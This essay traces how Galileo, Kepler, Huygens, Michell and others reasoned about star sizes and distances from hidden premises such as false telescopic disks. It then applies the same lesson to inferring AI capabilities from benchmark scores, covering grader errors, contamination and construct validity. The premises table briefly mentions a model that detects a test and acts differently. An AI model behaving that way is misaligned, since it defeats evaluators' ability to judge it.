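In 1610 Kepler published a reply to Galileo's *Starry Messenger* in which he argued against Giordano Bruno's view that the stars were suns with inhabited earths of their own. Kepler objected that the stars were too dim to be suns, and Graney (2019) quotes his argument in full in *The Starry Universe of Johannes Kepler*. He had no objection to inhabited worlds as such. Graney (2023), in *The Challenging History of Other Earths*, notes that Kepler wrote favourably about intelligent life on Jupiter.

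Kepler imagined 1,000 stars, each one arcminute wide, merged into a single disk. Area grows with the square of the width, so the disk would be √1000, or about 32, arcminutes across, roughly as wide as the sun. Galileo had reported more than 10,000 stars, which at the same size would form a disk about 100 arcminutes across and cover about ten times as much of the sky as the sun. If that disk were as bright as the sun per unit of area, the stars together would give about ten times as much light as the sun. But Kepler wrote that sunlight entering a dark room through a pinhole outshines all the stars.

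If the stars were suns, their distance would not make their visible disks look dimmer than an equal area of the sun's. If the sun moved to twice its distance, we would receive a quarter of its light, but it would also cover a quarter of the area in the sky, so each patch of a given apparent size would look as bright as before. Kepler's own answer was that a more distant star must be larger to look as wide as it does, so greater distance only makes it exceed the sun's size by more.

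The figure of 10,000 is generous, because most of those stars are invisible to the naked eye and nobody had found them to be a minute of arc wide. The argument holds without it. Graney (2021), in *Hey, Do We Look Like Suns to You?*, calculates that the sun appears as bright as 10 billion stars like Sirius. A one-millimetre hole in a ceiling three metres overhead looks about as wide as Kepler thought a large star looked, and sunlight through it would be as bright as nearly 15 million Siriuses. Even if Kepler had overestimated every star's width a hundredfold, the stars would still have been far too dim to be suns.

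Kepler tried to test independently the idea that stars are the same kind of body as the sun, which was Galileo's main reason for thinking they could be the same size. He compared the light of the stars with the area they seemed to cover, and he didn't have to assume how far away they were, how large they were, or whether the earth moved.

Galileo could have made the same comparison with his own, smaller disks. He estimated that the faintest stars were 5/6 of a second wide. If all 8,404 stars in the modern catalog of naked-eye stars were only that wide, and their surfaces were as bright as the sun's, the half above the horizon at any time would still give several hundred times as much light as the full moon. Kepler had made this argument to Galileo seven years before Galileo wrote his notes on Mizar.

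Kepler's test failed because it relied on another false premise, that the disks he saw were the stars' bodies. They are optical effects. If the stars were suns and the disks were their bodies, the night would be bright. It is dark, so at least one of those premises is false, and Kepler wrongly rejected the idea that the stars are suns. He thought Sirius was four arcminutes across, but a star with a surface as bright as the sun's would look as faint as Sirius if its disk were about 0.02 arcseconds across, 100,000 times narrower than the sun's.

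Kepler later came close to questioning the disks. Early in his *Epitome of Copernican Astronomy* he repeats that the stars are giants, but several hundred pages later he says that they are much smaller than the sun and that a skilled observer with a telescope sees them as points. *The Tychonic System* (Vanin, 2026) cites the later passage as Kepler's view. Graney treats that passage as an anomaly, because Kepler derived the tiny stars from assumptions about the density of matter and other observers kept reporting disks. Kepler's sun is unique in both passages. But if the stars look like points, nobody can tell how much sky they cover, and the brightness argument no longer works.

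### Scheiner and Locher

In Galileo's *Dialogue*, Simplicio reads from the *Mathematical Disquisitions*, a 1614 booklet by Johann Georg Locher, a student of the Jesuit astronomer Christoph Scheiner. Many historians have credited it to Scheiner, but *How to make the Earth orbit the Sun in 1614* (2019) gives reasons to think it is largely Locher's own work.

Graney (2021), in *Galileo Between Jesuits*, prints a short version of Brahe's argument. According to Copernicus, the earth's orbit is imperceptibly small compared with the sphere of the stars. But even the smallest visible star has a perceptible width, so it must be larger than the earth's orbit. Scheiner and Locher knew that some Copernicans accepted this conclusion and saw in it the majesty of the Creator, a response they thought "laughable".

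Graney says that this argument holds for any star with a measurable width and no detected parallax. That is true only if astronomers can detect a parallax as small as the star's disk. If the disk is 5 arcseconds wide but a parallax of up to an arcminute could escape notice, the star needs to be at least a twelfth as wide as the earth's orbit. That is still nearly 20 times as wide as the sun, so the objection is weaker for smaller disks but still applies.

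The Jesuit astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli revived Brahe's star-size argument against Copernicus in 1651. His telescopic disks were about a sixth as wide as Brahe's, but he also reduced the largest parallax that could have gone unnoticed to a sixth, or 10 seconds, which made the minimum distance to the stars six times as great. The Copernican system therefore still required stars about as large as Brahe had calculated.

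In the *Dialogue*, Salviati tries to explain the missing parallax by suggesting that the stars may be five, seven or twelve times farther off than 2,160 AU. By his own figures, that would make the faintest visible stars five, seven or twelve times as wide as the sun.

### What the observations could decide

| Astronomer | Premise held fixed | Resulting universe |
|---|---|---|
| Galileo | A star is as large as the sun | The earth moves among sun-sized stars, hundreds or thousands of AU away |
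| Brahe | Stars are comparable in size to the sun and planets | The earth is at rest, with the stars just beyond Saturn |
| Marius | Stars are not enormous (unstated, supplied by Graney) | The earth is at rest, with the stars near enough to show disks |
| Kepler | The earth moves, so the stars must be very distant | A small, brilliant sun surrounded by huge, dim stars |
| Scheiner and Locher | Stars larger than the earth's orbit are not credible | The earth is at rest, with stars of moderate size |

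Vanin objects to Graney's account, arguing that Galileo's star diameters were upper limits and that the sun-sized star was only a working hypothesis. If the disks were narrower than Galileo measured, sun-sized stars could be far enough away to show no parallax. Salviati's wording partly supports the upper-limit reading, since he says a first-magnitude star is no more than 5 seconds wide. But he then treats 2,160 AU as the star's distance, not as a minimum.

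The observations did rule out some combinations of premises. If the earth moves and the disks are real, the bright stars must be larger than the sun, because otherwise their parallax would be obvious. If the disks are real, the stars must also have dimmer surfaces than the sun, whether or not the earth moves.

Small stars just beyond Saturn and giant stars thousands of AU away would show the same disks, and astronomers at the time could not have detected a parallax in either case. Distant suns with illusory disks also fitted the observations. More precise measurements of the disks could not have decided between these three possibilities. Astronomers first had to find out whether the disks were real or illusory.

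## How the premises about stars were finally tested

Christiaan Huygens tested the disks by blackening his eyepiece with a thin layer of soot. In *Systema Saturnium* (1659), the book in which he explained Saturn's ring, he reported that the stars then shrank to points with no width, while the moon and planets kept their size, as Graney (2020) recounts in *Draft Paper on Jacques Cassini, Johannes Kepler and the Starry Universe*. *Oeuvres complètes. Tome XV* (1925), an edited volume of Huygens's works, adds that he could also make the disks appear by covering the front lens except for a small opening, as the astronomer Johannes Hevelius did. Huygens attributed these disks to some deception of sight, but he could not say what kind, because Francesco Maria Grimaldi did not discover the first effects of diffraction until several years later.

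John Flamsteed, England's first Astronomer Royal, thought the stars' disks were real. *Systema Saturnium* had assumed that soot dims a star without otherwise changing its image. Flamsteed disagreed, arguing that soot lets only thin rays of light through and so makes a real disk look smaller than it is. But if soot made Sirius look smaller, it should have done the same to Jupiter, and Huygens had found that planets did not shrink.

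Flamsteed had better evidence from his own observation on 22 October 1672, when he looked at Mercury and Sirius through an opening three-quarters of an inch wide. He measured Mercury at 16 arcseconds or a little less and Sirius at 15, and noted that both had well-defined edges but that Sirius's were sharper. Anyone who took Mercury's sharp edge as a sign of a solid body had even more reason to think Sirius was one too.

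### Stars behind the moon

In 1717 the French astronomer Jacques Cassini measured Sirius through a 34-foot telescope with its opening reduced to an inch and a half, and found a disk 5 arcseconds wide. He also believed he had detected a parallax of 6 arcseconds. Together these measurements implied that Sirius was as wide as the distance from the earth to the sun, much like the giant stars Brahe had thought absurd.

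Edmond Halley replied in 1720 with *Some Remarks on a Late Essay of Mr. Cassini*. The moon sometimes passes in front of Aldebaran and Spica, two of the brightest stars. Halley points out that they vanish at once, from full brightness, when the moon's dark edge reaches them, and reappear just as suddenly. The moon takes about an hour to move its own width against the stars, or about half an arcsecond per second. It would therefore need about eight seconds to cover a disk 4 arcseconds wide, and longer if the star went in at a slant.

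The moon never covers Sirius, so Halley had to compare it with Aldebaran and Spica, which the moon does cover. He judged Sirius to be less than twice as bright as either star, and so less than √2 times as wide. A telescope that gave Sirius a disk of 5 arcseconds should then give the other two disks of about 4, but their sudden disappearance behind the moon showed that they were less than one arcsecond wide. His estimate of the brightness was poor, since Sirius is more than eight times as bright as either star, but the correct figure still gives them disks of a little under 2 arcseconds, which is too wide for a star that vanishes at once. Halley suspected that the narrow opening of Cassini's telescope had created the disk. He also distrusted the parallax, because Sirius stands low in the sky at Paris and changes in the density of the air could shift its position by 7 or 8 arcseconds.

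Jeremiah Horrocks and William Crabtree had seen stars vanish in this way long before, when they watched the moon cross the Pleiades. Hevelius published Horrocks's account in 1662. Horrocks drew the same conclusion, that a body of any real width would have disappeared gradually.

This is a better test than the soot, since it requires only that the moon is nearer than the star and moves at a known rate. It does not depend on the star's distance or size, or on whether the earth moves. Galileo had every instrument it needed. But it could not measure a star's true width. A disk less than an arcsecond wide might be a tenth or a ten-thousandth of an arcsecond across, and the distance rule would give a different distance for each.

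### Herschel's artificial stars

William Herschel, who had discovered Uranus in 1781, wanted a way to tell false disks from real ones. Karl Harding had just found a faint moving object, now known as the asteroid Juno, and Herschel hoped to measure it. He describes his experiments in *Experiments for Ascertaining How Far Telescopes Will Enable Us to Determine Very Small Angles* (1805).

He made tiny globules of silver by holding the end of a wire in a candle flame, measured them under a microscope, and set them on a post in his garden about 200 feet from his telescope. In sunshine each globule showed a bright spot that looked like the disk of a star. He varied the opening of the telescope and compared the magnified spot with painted circles. With the whole 8.8-inch mirror uncovered, the spot matched a circle 0.31 inches across. With 5 inches open it matched a circle of 0.40 inches, and with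 3 inches open, one of about 0.465 inches.

A smaller opening also admits less light, which might have blurred the image and made it look wider. To check this, Herschel covered the middle of the mirror and left only an outer ring exposed, from 6.5 to 8.8 inches. The ring reflected less than half the light of the whole mirror, but the spot shrank to slightly under 0.18 inches. The change therefore depended on which part of the mirror he used, and dimness alone could not have caused it.

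Herschel still had to show that real shapes behaved differently. Two globules lit from one side looked like small half-moons, and the gap between them stayed the same whether he used the inner part of the mirror, the outer part or all of it. When he tried the test on Vega, the star's disk was smallest with the outer part of the mirror, larger with the whole mirror and largest with the inner part. He concluded that this test would have shown that the stars' disks were false even if nobody had already known.

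He had first tried the method on objects whose size he had measured under a microscope, so he knew it worked without assuming anything about stars. He also reported that below a quarter of an arcsecond he could not tell a real disk from a false one, so he could not settle whether Juno's was real.

### Airy's explanation

By Herschel's time astronomers had good reason to reject the disks as real, but could not explain what caused them. His son John Herschel saw in 1828 that the wave theory of light could explain a central disk with rings round it. Waves from different parts of the lens arrive in step at the centre of the image and increasingly out of step farther out, until at a certain distance they cancel and leave a dark ring. But he thought the theory did not explain why brighter stars had larger disks. The difference could not lie in the stars themselves, because a passing cloud made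 the disks shrink to points.

George Airy worked out the pattern in 1835. *On the telescopic disks of stars* sets out his results. If a telescope's opening has a radius of *a* inches, the first dark ring lies 2.76/*a* arcseconds from the centre for every star. In modern notation, the angle is 1.22 λ/*D* radians, where λ is the wavelength of the light and *D* is the diameter of the opening. Inside that ring the light fades gradually, falling to half its central strength at 1.17/*a* arcseconds and to about a tenth at 1.97/*a*.

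A bright star looks wider than a faint one because the eye can detect more of the dim outer part of its pattern. With a faint star, anything below half the central brightness may be invisible, so the disk seems to end at 1.17/*a*. With a bright star, the eye may still detect a tenth of the central brightness, so the disk seems to end at 1.97/*a*. The bright star therefore looks about 1.7 times as wide.

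Airy's formula fits the old measurements well. For Cassini's opening, *a* is 0.75, so a bright star should appear about 5.3 arcseconds wide, and he had measured 5. Flamsteed's opening was half as wide, which makes the first dark ring 14.7 arcseconds across, and he had measured Sirius at 15. Both men had measured carefully, but their telescopes produced the widths they found.

The formula also explains why the earlier tests worked. Soot dims the whole pattern, so less of it is bright enough for the eye to detect, and the star appears to shrink to a point. A planet's disk keeps its width because it is bright almost to its edge. When the moon covers a star, it blocks light from what is nearly a single point, so the entire disk disappears at once.

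Some astronomers missed the part about brightness. As late as 1879, George Hunt complained in a letter to *The Observatory* that the wave theory did not explain why disks varied from star to star. The editors replied that the dark ring marks only the greatest possible extent of the disk.

### Sirius as a distant sun

Once the disks were gone, the distance rule no longer gave a distance, because it needed a star's apparent size. In *Cosmotheoros*, published in 1698, three years after his death, Huygens kept Galileo's other premise, that a star is equal to the sun, and repeated the rule that follows from it. But he recognized the problem, writing that even the brightest stars look like points in a telescope, "without any perceivable breadth".

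He compared brightness instead. He closed one end of a twelve-foot tube with a thin plate that had a hole 1/144 of an inch wide, and pointed it at the sun. Through the hole he could see a piece of the sun 1/182 as wide as the whole, but it was still much brighter than Sirius. He then put a tiny glass bead against a similar hole, which reduced the width by a further factor of 152. The light now seemed about as bright as Sirius. Together, the two reductions left a piece 1/27,664 as wide as the sun (182 × 152 = 27,664).

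A sun 27,664 times farther away would look that many times narrower, but, as in Kepler's brightness argument, each part of its disk would look just as bright. It would send us the same amount of light as the piece of sun Huygens saw through the bead. If Sirius is equal to the sun, it must be 27,664 AU away. Huygens gave Sirius's apparent width as about a fifteenth of an arcsecond, 75 times narrower than the disk Cassini later measured.

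This calculation uses a stronger premise than Galileo's. It assumes that the star gives off as much light as the sun, which depends on the brightness of its surface as well as its size. He was open about the assumption, and others made it too. Francis Robartes told the Dublin Philosophical Society in 1693 that "as a reasonable medium" one could presume the stars to be about the size of the sun. The Edward Worth Library's *The Orion Nebula and Sirius* quotes his paper.

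Huygens also mentioned a pair of stars in the middle of the Great Bear's tail, which must be either Mizar's two stars or Mizar and its neighbour Alcor. He wrote that they differ greatly in brightness and that the brighter is probably nearer, yet their separation never changes during the year. If he meant Mizar's own two stars, Galileo's distances ruled out this constant separation. Huygens took it as evidence that the stars are immensely far away, and did not consider that the two might be close together in space.

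### Michell's warning

The English clergyman John Michell made the assumption more carefully. In *An Inquiry into the Probable Parallax, and Magnitude of the Fixed Stars* (1767), he supposed that the stars were on average equal to the sun "in magnitude and natural brightness". He then used Saturn as an intermediate step in comparing them with the sun, because it looks roughly as bright as a bright star and shines by reflected sunlight.

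Saturn is 2,082 times as far from the sun's centre as the sun's own surface is, so sunlight is 2,082² times weaker there than at that surface. Even if Saturn reflected all of it, a patch of Saturn would look 2,082² times dimmer than a patch of the sun of the same apparent size. Saturn also looks 105 times narrower than the sun, which reduces its light by another factor of 105². The sun would therefore give us (2,082 × 105)², or nearly 220,000², times as much light as Saturn, and would look as bright as Saturn from about 220,000 AU. If Saturn reflects only a quarter or a sixth of the light that falls on it, that distance becomes two or about two and a half times as great, respectively. Michell settled on a parallax of one arcsecond for Sirius, measured across the full width of the earth's orbit, which corresponds to about 410,000 AU.

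He warned that "there may be a very great difference amongst them in both these respects", meaning size and brightness, and that the method could be far wrong for any particular star. He expected the average to be nearly right, and he had a reason to think the errors would be limited. A star has to give off 100 times as much light to look equally bright from ten times as far away, so an error in the assumed light changes the distance only by the square root of that error. For stars with equally bright surfaces, 100 times the light means ten times the width and a thousand times the volume.

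Michell's paper also undermines Galileo's use of double stars. Michell calculated how often two stars would appear very close together if chance alone had scattered them over the sky. For the pair known as Beta Capricorni, about 3⅓ arcminutes apart among some 230 stars at least as bright, he put the odds against a chance pairing at 80 to 1. He counted every pair twice, so the odds are nearer 160 to 1. For the six brightest Pleiades, he found odds of about 500,000 to 1. Most stars that appear this close together must then belong to real groups. If so, the fainter star of a close pair gives off less light than its companion and need not be farther away, whereas Galileo had supposed that the fainter star of Mizar was.

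Michell also saw how to use such groups to test the premise. If one star revolved around another and their distance from Earth was known, astronomers could calculate the central star's mass from the period and size of the orbit. They could then compare how much light the star and the sun each gave off relative to their mass, without assuming that the two were alike.

### Parallax and spectra

Friedrich Bessel published the first reliable parallax in 1838, for the faint star 61 Cygni. According to Big Think's *How far away are the stars?*, Thomas Henderson had observed Alpha Centauri in 1833 but did not publish his result until 1839, and Wilhelm Struve gave a preliminary figure for Vega in 1837 and published a better one in 1840. Bessel found that 61 Cygni shifts by about a third of an arcsecond when the observer moves one AU, which puts it about 660,000 AU away. He measured the shift against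 two fainter stars close to it in the sky, much as Salviati had proposed in the *Dialogue*. The air changes the apparent positions of neighbouring stars by nearly the same amount, so this method largely avoided the problem Halley had found in Cassini's work.

Measuring a star's distance by parallax does not depend on either of Galileo's premises, so the result can test both. The calculation does not use the star's width or brightness. It requires knowing that the earth moves, which James Bradley had shown in the 1720s by another effect, and that the comparison stars are much farther away. Astronomers can then combine the distance with the star's apparent brightness to calculate how much light it emits. Sirius emits about 25 times as much as the sun.

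Spectra showed that stars are the same kind of body as the sun. Around 1860 Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that each chemical element absorbs and emits light at its own set of wavelengths, which explained the dark lines in sunlight. In 1864 William Huggins and William Allen Miller identified sodium, calcium and iron in the light of the star Aldebaran. These elements also produce lines in the sun's spectrum.

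A spectrum also shows how hot a star's surface is. The surface of Sirius is at nearly 10,000 kelvin and the sun's is at about 5,800. Light output per unit of area rises with the fourth power of the temperature, so each patch of Sirius shines almost nine times as strongly as an equal patch of the sun. Sirius gives off 25 times as much light as the sun in total, so it must have nearly three times the surface area and be about 1.7 times as wide.

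### Dividing the error

Galileo's rule assumes that a star is as large as the sun and that the disk seen in the telescope is the star's body. Suppose the star is actually *d* times as wide as the sun, and the disk is *m* times as wide as the star's true angular width. The star's true distance is then *d* × *m* times the distance the rule gives, so each premise contributes a separate factor to the error.

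Graney reports that Cassini calculated that Sirius, if it were the size of the sun, would have to be 384 AU away to show a 5-arcsecond disk. Sirius is 8.6 light-years away, or about 544,000 AU, so the answer is too small by a factor of 1,400. The assumption about size accounts for a factor of 1.7 and the disk for a factor of more than 800.

Galileo put Mizar at 300 AU, but it is about 80 light-years away, or roughly 5 million AU. Its brighter star is a pair too close for his telescope to separate, and each member is between two and three times as wide as the sun. Correcting for a width of 2.4 suns still leaves his distance too small by a factor of about 7,000. Galileo measured the star as 6 arcseconds wide, but a sun-sized star at Mizar's distance would have been less than a thousandth of an arcsecond wide.

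Huygens's error breaks down differently. His distance for Sirius was too small by a factor of 20. Correcting for the star's real light output, about 25 times the Sun's, multiplies the distance by √25, or about 5, and Big Think gives the result as 2.2 light-years. The remaining factor of 4 comes mostly from the difficulty of matching a speck of sunlight by eye with a star remembered from the night before.

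| Estimate | Distance found (AU) | True distance (AU) | Error from treating the star as a sun | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sirius, from Cassini's disk | 384 | 544,000 | 1.7 times | about 800 times (false disk) |
| Mizar, from Galileo's disk | 300 | about 5 million | 2 to 3 times | about 7,000 times (false disk) |
| Sirius, from Huygens's brightness match | 27,664 | 544,000 | 5 times | 4 times (comparison by eye) |

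Michell's 410,000 AU for Sirius is much more accurate than any of these, but only because two errors happened to partly cancel. He treated Sirius and Saturn as equally bright, though Sirius always looks brighter, and this put the star too far away. He also assumed that it gives off only as much light as the Sun, which put it too near. If he had corrected only its light output, he would have placed it about two million AU away, nearly four times its true distance.

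The premise that stars are as large as the sun was therefore roughly right for Sirius and Mizar. It would have misled Galileo about Betelgeuse, which is hundreds of times as wide as the sun, so Michell's warning about particular stars was sound. The false disk would also have distorted his estimate for Betelgeuse, and for the star whose distance he did work out, it caused an error thousands of times larger than the assumption about size did.

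Galileo wrote "if" before his assumption about the size of stars, which was a smaller error than his measurement of their disks. He had no way to measure a star's true size, so he could hardly overlook that he was assuming it. But he could see a disk in the telescope and measure its width repeatedly, and Marius saw disks too. Repeating the measurement with the same telescope only reproduced the error. Covering the front lens with a card that had a smaller hole would have made Mizar's disk grow, showing that its width depended on the telescope.

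## The premises between a benchmark score and a capability claim

Galileo's rule for the distance of a star used two premises, but he stated only one of them as an assumption. People often make claims about AI systems without stating any assumptions, such as "The model scored 80% on a reasoning benchmark, so it can reason." Inferring the ability from the score requires at least five premises.

| Premise | What would make it false | How correcting it changes the estimate |
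|---|---|---|
| The grader is right | The grader rejects correct answers or accepts wrong ones | Up for rejected correct answers, down for accepted wrong ones |
| The tasks were not in the training data | The model met the tasks or their solutions in training, which evaluators call contamination | Down |
| The tasks represent the ability | The benchmark covers only part of what people mean by reasoning | Down if the model is weaker at the rest, up if it is stronger |
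| The test conditions let the model show what it can do and do not change how it behaves | A strict format, a short limit or missing tools hold the model back, or the model detects the test and acts differently | Up if the conditions held it back, down if it does better only when tested |
| Success carries over to other settings | Real work involves missing information, long projects or unclear requests | Usually down |

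*The Benchmarking Epistemology* borrows the testing theorist Michael Kane's comparison of the steps from score to conclusion with the spans of a bridge. If one step fails, the conclusion can fail too, but the size of the error matters. If correcting the grader moves the score from 80% to 79%, hardly any conclusion changes. Errors can also offset each other and go unnoticed, as Michell's did for Sirius. For example, contamination might add ten points to a score while a strict grader takes ten away.

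A grader can mark a model wrong for following instructions. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) gave 53 models 1,000 short puzzles from the bAbI benchmark and told them to answer each with a single word. But 52 of the puzzles ask for a two-step route. The route from the office to the garden, for example, is "west north" in the answer key, so a model that follows the instruction and answers "west" gets no credit. On these 52 puzzles, 47 of the models scored zero.

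A benchmark's tasks can also be unrepresentative, even when every answer in its key is right. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that students sit without calculators. The examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not show how well a model handles awkward numbers.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) notes that users care less about a benchmark score than about whether a system can do their mathematics. In *The Evaluation Trap*, Kalaitzidis (2026) calls the inference from benchmark performance to the broader capability the "transferability assumption", and argues that people who make it without noticing also miss the gap between the two.

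### The theory behind an average

Jo and Wilson's point about implicit theories of capability applies even to a plain average such as 80%. Averaging, which nearly all benchmark reports use, fits classical test theory, a model of test scores from the early twentieth century:

φ = θ + ε

Here φ is the observed score, θ is the test-taker's true score, and ε is random error. The theory assumes that the errors average out to zero and are unrelated to ability, so the average score over many equivalent versions of the test would approach θ. For a single question *i*, the equation becomes φᵢ = θᵢ + εᵢ, and the overall capability is the average of the θᵢ. Every question counts equally, so it makes no difference which fifth of the questions the model got wrong.

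Item response theory, which lies behind many adaptive school and college tests, links the underlying ability to each answer:

Pr(φᵢ = 1 | θ) = σ(*a*ᵢθ − *b*ᵢ)

The left side is the probability that a test-taker with ability θ answers question *i* correctly. On the right, *b*ᵢ is the question's difficulty and *a*ᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. If θ and *a*ᵢ are both 1, the chance of success is 73% on a question of difficulty 0 and 27% on one of difficulty 2. For several abilities, θ and *a*ᵢ become lists with one number per ability, and *a*ᵢθ becomes the sum of the products of matching entries.

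Two models with the same average score can differ in ability under this theory. Take a test of two questions, both of difficulty 0, with *a* = 2 for the first and *a* = 0.5 for the second. If one model answers only the first question correctly and another answers only the second correctly, both score 50%. The ability that best fits the answers is about +0.86 for the first model and −0.86 for the second, because the answer to the first question is stronger evidence of ability.

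Other theories divide capability into skills. In a cognitive diagnostic model, the researcher lists the skills that each question requires. A test-taker who has all the skills for question *i* answers it correctly with probability 1 − *s*ᵢ, where *s*ᵢ is the chance of a slip. Anyone else answers it correctly with probability *g*ᵢ, the chance of a lucky guess. A Bayesian network adds links between the skills, so that mastery of one can depend on mastery of another.

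Jo and Wilson applied all four theories to their seven small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They took four tasks from LMEntry, a benchmark of elementary language tasks such as deciding which of two words has more letters. They took another four from BIG-Bench Hard, with questions about causation, similar films, logical fallacies and sarcasm. Item response theory ranked the models much as averaging did, but it sometimes separated models that averaging could not, and it needed fewer questions to do so.

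Estimates of particular skills were less stable. From the same answers, the Bayesian network gave the tested models markedly higher scores for social reasoning than the cognitive diagnostic model did. The diagnostic model could account for poor results on the film questions only by lowering its estimate of social reasoning. The network included an extra skill, world knowledge, on which the film and causation questions also depended. The tested models did badly on those questions but comparatively well on sarcasm, so the network attributed more of their errors to missing knowledge.

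Concluding from the first analysis that these models are weak at social reasoning would mean relying on a diagram of skills that the researchers drew in advance. Jo and Wilson offer their diagrams as demonstrations, and the models' answers alone do not show which diagram is right. This is Duhem's problem again, because a wrong answer about films does not show which of the required skills the model lacked.

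### When wording is not noise

Classical test theory treats a model's mistakes as random, but models often react to wording in a systematic way. Jo and Wilson therefore add a term to the equation:

φᵢ = θᵢ + *s*(*x*ᵢ) + εᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is the wording of question *i*, and *s*(*x*ᵢ) is how much that wording raises or lowers the result. A benchmark usually has one wording for each question, and the same people write them all, so their habits can push the whole score in one direction. Adding more questions in the same style does not remove this effect.

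To measure it, they compared each model's score on the original questions with its average over 20 rewordings of each. The scores differed by up to 15 percentage points, in either direction. On a rhyming task, one Llama model scored below its average with the original wording, while two models from other families scored above theirs. On the causation questions, a smaller Qwen model scored higher than a larger one with the original wording but lower after the rewording. The shifts were generally smaller for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, at up to about 8 points on the film questions. None of these models is among the strongest today, so we can't tell from these figures how much wording matters for current ones.

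The correction has its own premise, which is that the effects of wording average out to zero over all the natural ways to ask a question. Nobody knows what that full range looks like, so testing twenty rewordings can show that a score is unstable, but not that the average score across them is the true score.

Jo and Wilson propose that evaluators publish an Evaluation Card with four entries. The first states what a higher score means. The second describes how the tasks are structured, including any skills they share. The third lists what the evaluators varied and what they held fixed, such as the wording or the model's settings. The last reports whether the conclusions hold under other plausible theories of capability.

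An opposing view is that benchmarks are engineering aids. Developers want a quick, simple number that everyone calculates the same way, and precisely what it measures doesn't matter as long as it rises when the product improves. Jo and Wilson accept this use, but reply that it still involves assumptions about which differences are noise, and that people reuse the scores for larger claims. Their results partly support the opposing view, because the models' ranking hardly depended on the theory. A team choosing between two versions of a model may need only the average. The card matters when someone publishes a claim about what a model can or cannot do.

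### How designers defend their benchmarks

Benchmark designers are well placed to defend these premises, and Bean and colleagues checked how often they do. The study examines construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. The researchers filtered 46,114 articles from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 by keyword and with a language model, then had 29 experts read the remaining articles, which left 445 that introduced a benchmark.

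About 78% of the articles defined what they meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Just over half of the articles (53%) gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took all their tasks from easily obtained datasets, and another 27% took some of them from such datasets. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and about a third compared the results with a human baseline.

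These figures count what the articles reported. A benchmark can measure an ability well even if its designers never argued that it does, just as an untested premise can be true. The experts also had to use judgment, and when two of them read the same article, they agreed moderately, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

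Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers define the ability being tested, measure only that ability, choose representative tasks, report the limits of any reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics, study the models' errors and justify the benchmark's validity. They then apply their eight recommendations to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems whose creators described it as useful for probing "informal reasoning ability".

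GSM8K has several strengths. Its problems were written for the benchmark and checked by people, and its paper reports results over multiple runs. But the paper attributes the difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and the benchmark does not separate the two. Arithmetic slips can also lower a model's score, so the reviewers suggest letting the model give an expression, such as 12 × 7 − 5, and having the grader calculate it. Models have also done significantly worse on a new set of similar problems, probably because the original problems were in the training data.

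The reviewers conclude that GSM8K is generally valid for school mathematics, but that its link to logical reasoning needs more explanation. A score of 80% is therefore better evidence that a model can solve most school word problems than that it can reason logically.

### Whether tests of one ability agree

Two benchmarks that both measure reasoning should rank models in a similar order, and a reasoning benchmark should agree less with a knowledge benchmark. Psychologists call the first kind of evidence convergent and the second discriminant. Desai and colleagues looked for both in 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety, grouped by what their designers said they measured. They excluded four benchmarks on which the leading models had scores too close together and four, including bAbI, on which scores depended on whether models followed the answer format.

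Capability benchmarks agreed with others in their group, but they often agreed just as well with benchmarks in other groups. By this measure, rankings for reasoning and knowledge were indistinguishable, though summarization rankings differed. Safety benchmarks often disagreed even within a group. For refusal of harmful requests, detection of unsafe content and social bias, many pairs of rankings had correlations near or below zero. Desai and colleagues do not take this as proof of bad design, because a word like "bias" may cover several separate things.

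They checked the result on individual answers with a simple item response model. They held back some answers and predicted them once with a single ability for each model across a pair of benchmarks and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They measured accuracy on a scale from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect prediction. Using separate abilities raised accuracy by 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks and by 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark. There was therefore no more reason to separate reasoning from knowledge than to separate one reasoning test from another.

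Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, which are scored by multiple choice, exact match to an answer key, or a language model. Sharing a format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a subject did (0.275 against 0.138). When they grouped the formats into just two, graded by a language model or not, the effect of format rose to 0.526 and sharing a subject no longer helped predict agreement. Agreement between tests is weak evidence if they share a method, as when Galileo and Marius agreed that stars had disks because both looked through small telescopes.

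BBQ, a test of social bias, appears to belong with the reasoning benchmarks instead. In one question, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked which of them is strong. The correct choice is "not answerable". A biased model may choose John, but so may a model that reasons badly. Across the models, accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. Developers often report BBQ as their only measure of bias when they release a commercial model, so an improvement in reasoning could be mistaken for a reduction in bias.

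Model size is another possible explanation for the overlap between reasoning and knowledge. The open models in the study ranged from 0.5 to 685 billion parameters, and larger models tend to do better at almost everything. Height and vocabulary would also rise together in a group of children aged four to fourteen, because both increase with age. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of such a general factor. Kearns finds that the abilities the usual statistical methods extract from benchmark scores are often proxies for model size. A method that treats size separately fitted the scores better and was more accurate on benchmarks left out of the fitting.

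Reasoning and knowledge may therefore be distinct abilities in a model even though the benchmarks don't separate them. But a high rank on a reasoning benchmark is poor evidence of reasoning in particular, since a model that is better overall would rank just as high.

### A network of relations or an argument for each use

Psychologists have long disagreed about what it takes to validate a test. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) introduced the nomological network, a theory of how an ability relates to particular tasks and to other abilities. Researchers then check whether the scores show those relations. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that this is the best approach for language models, and that researchers should build the network before they write the benchmark.

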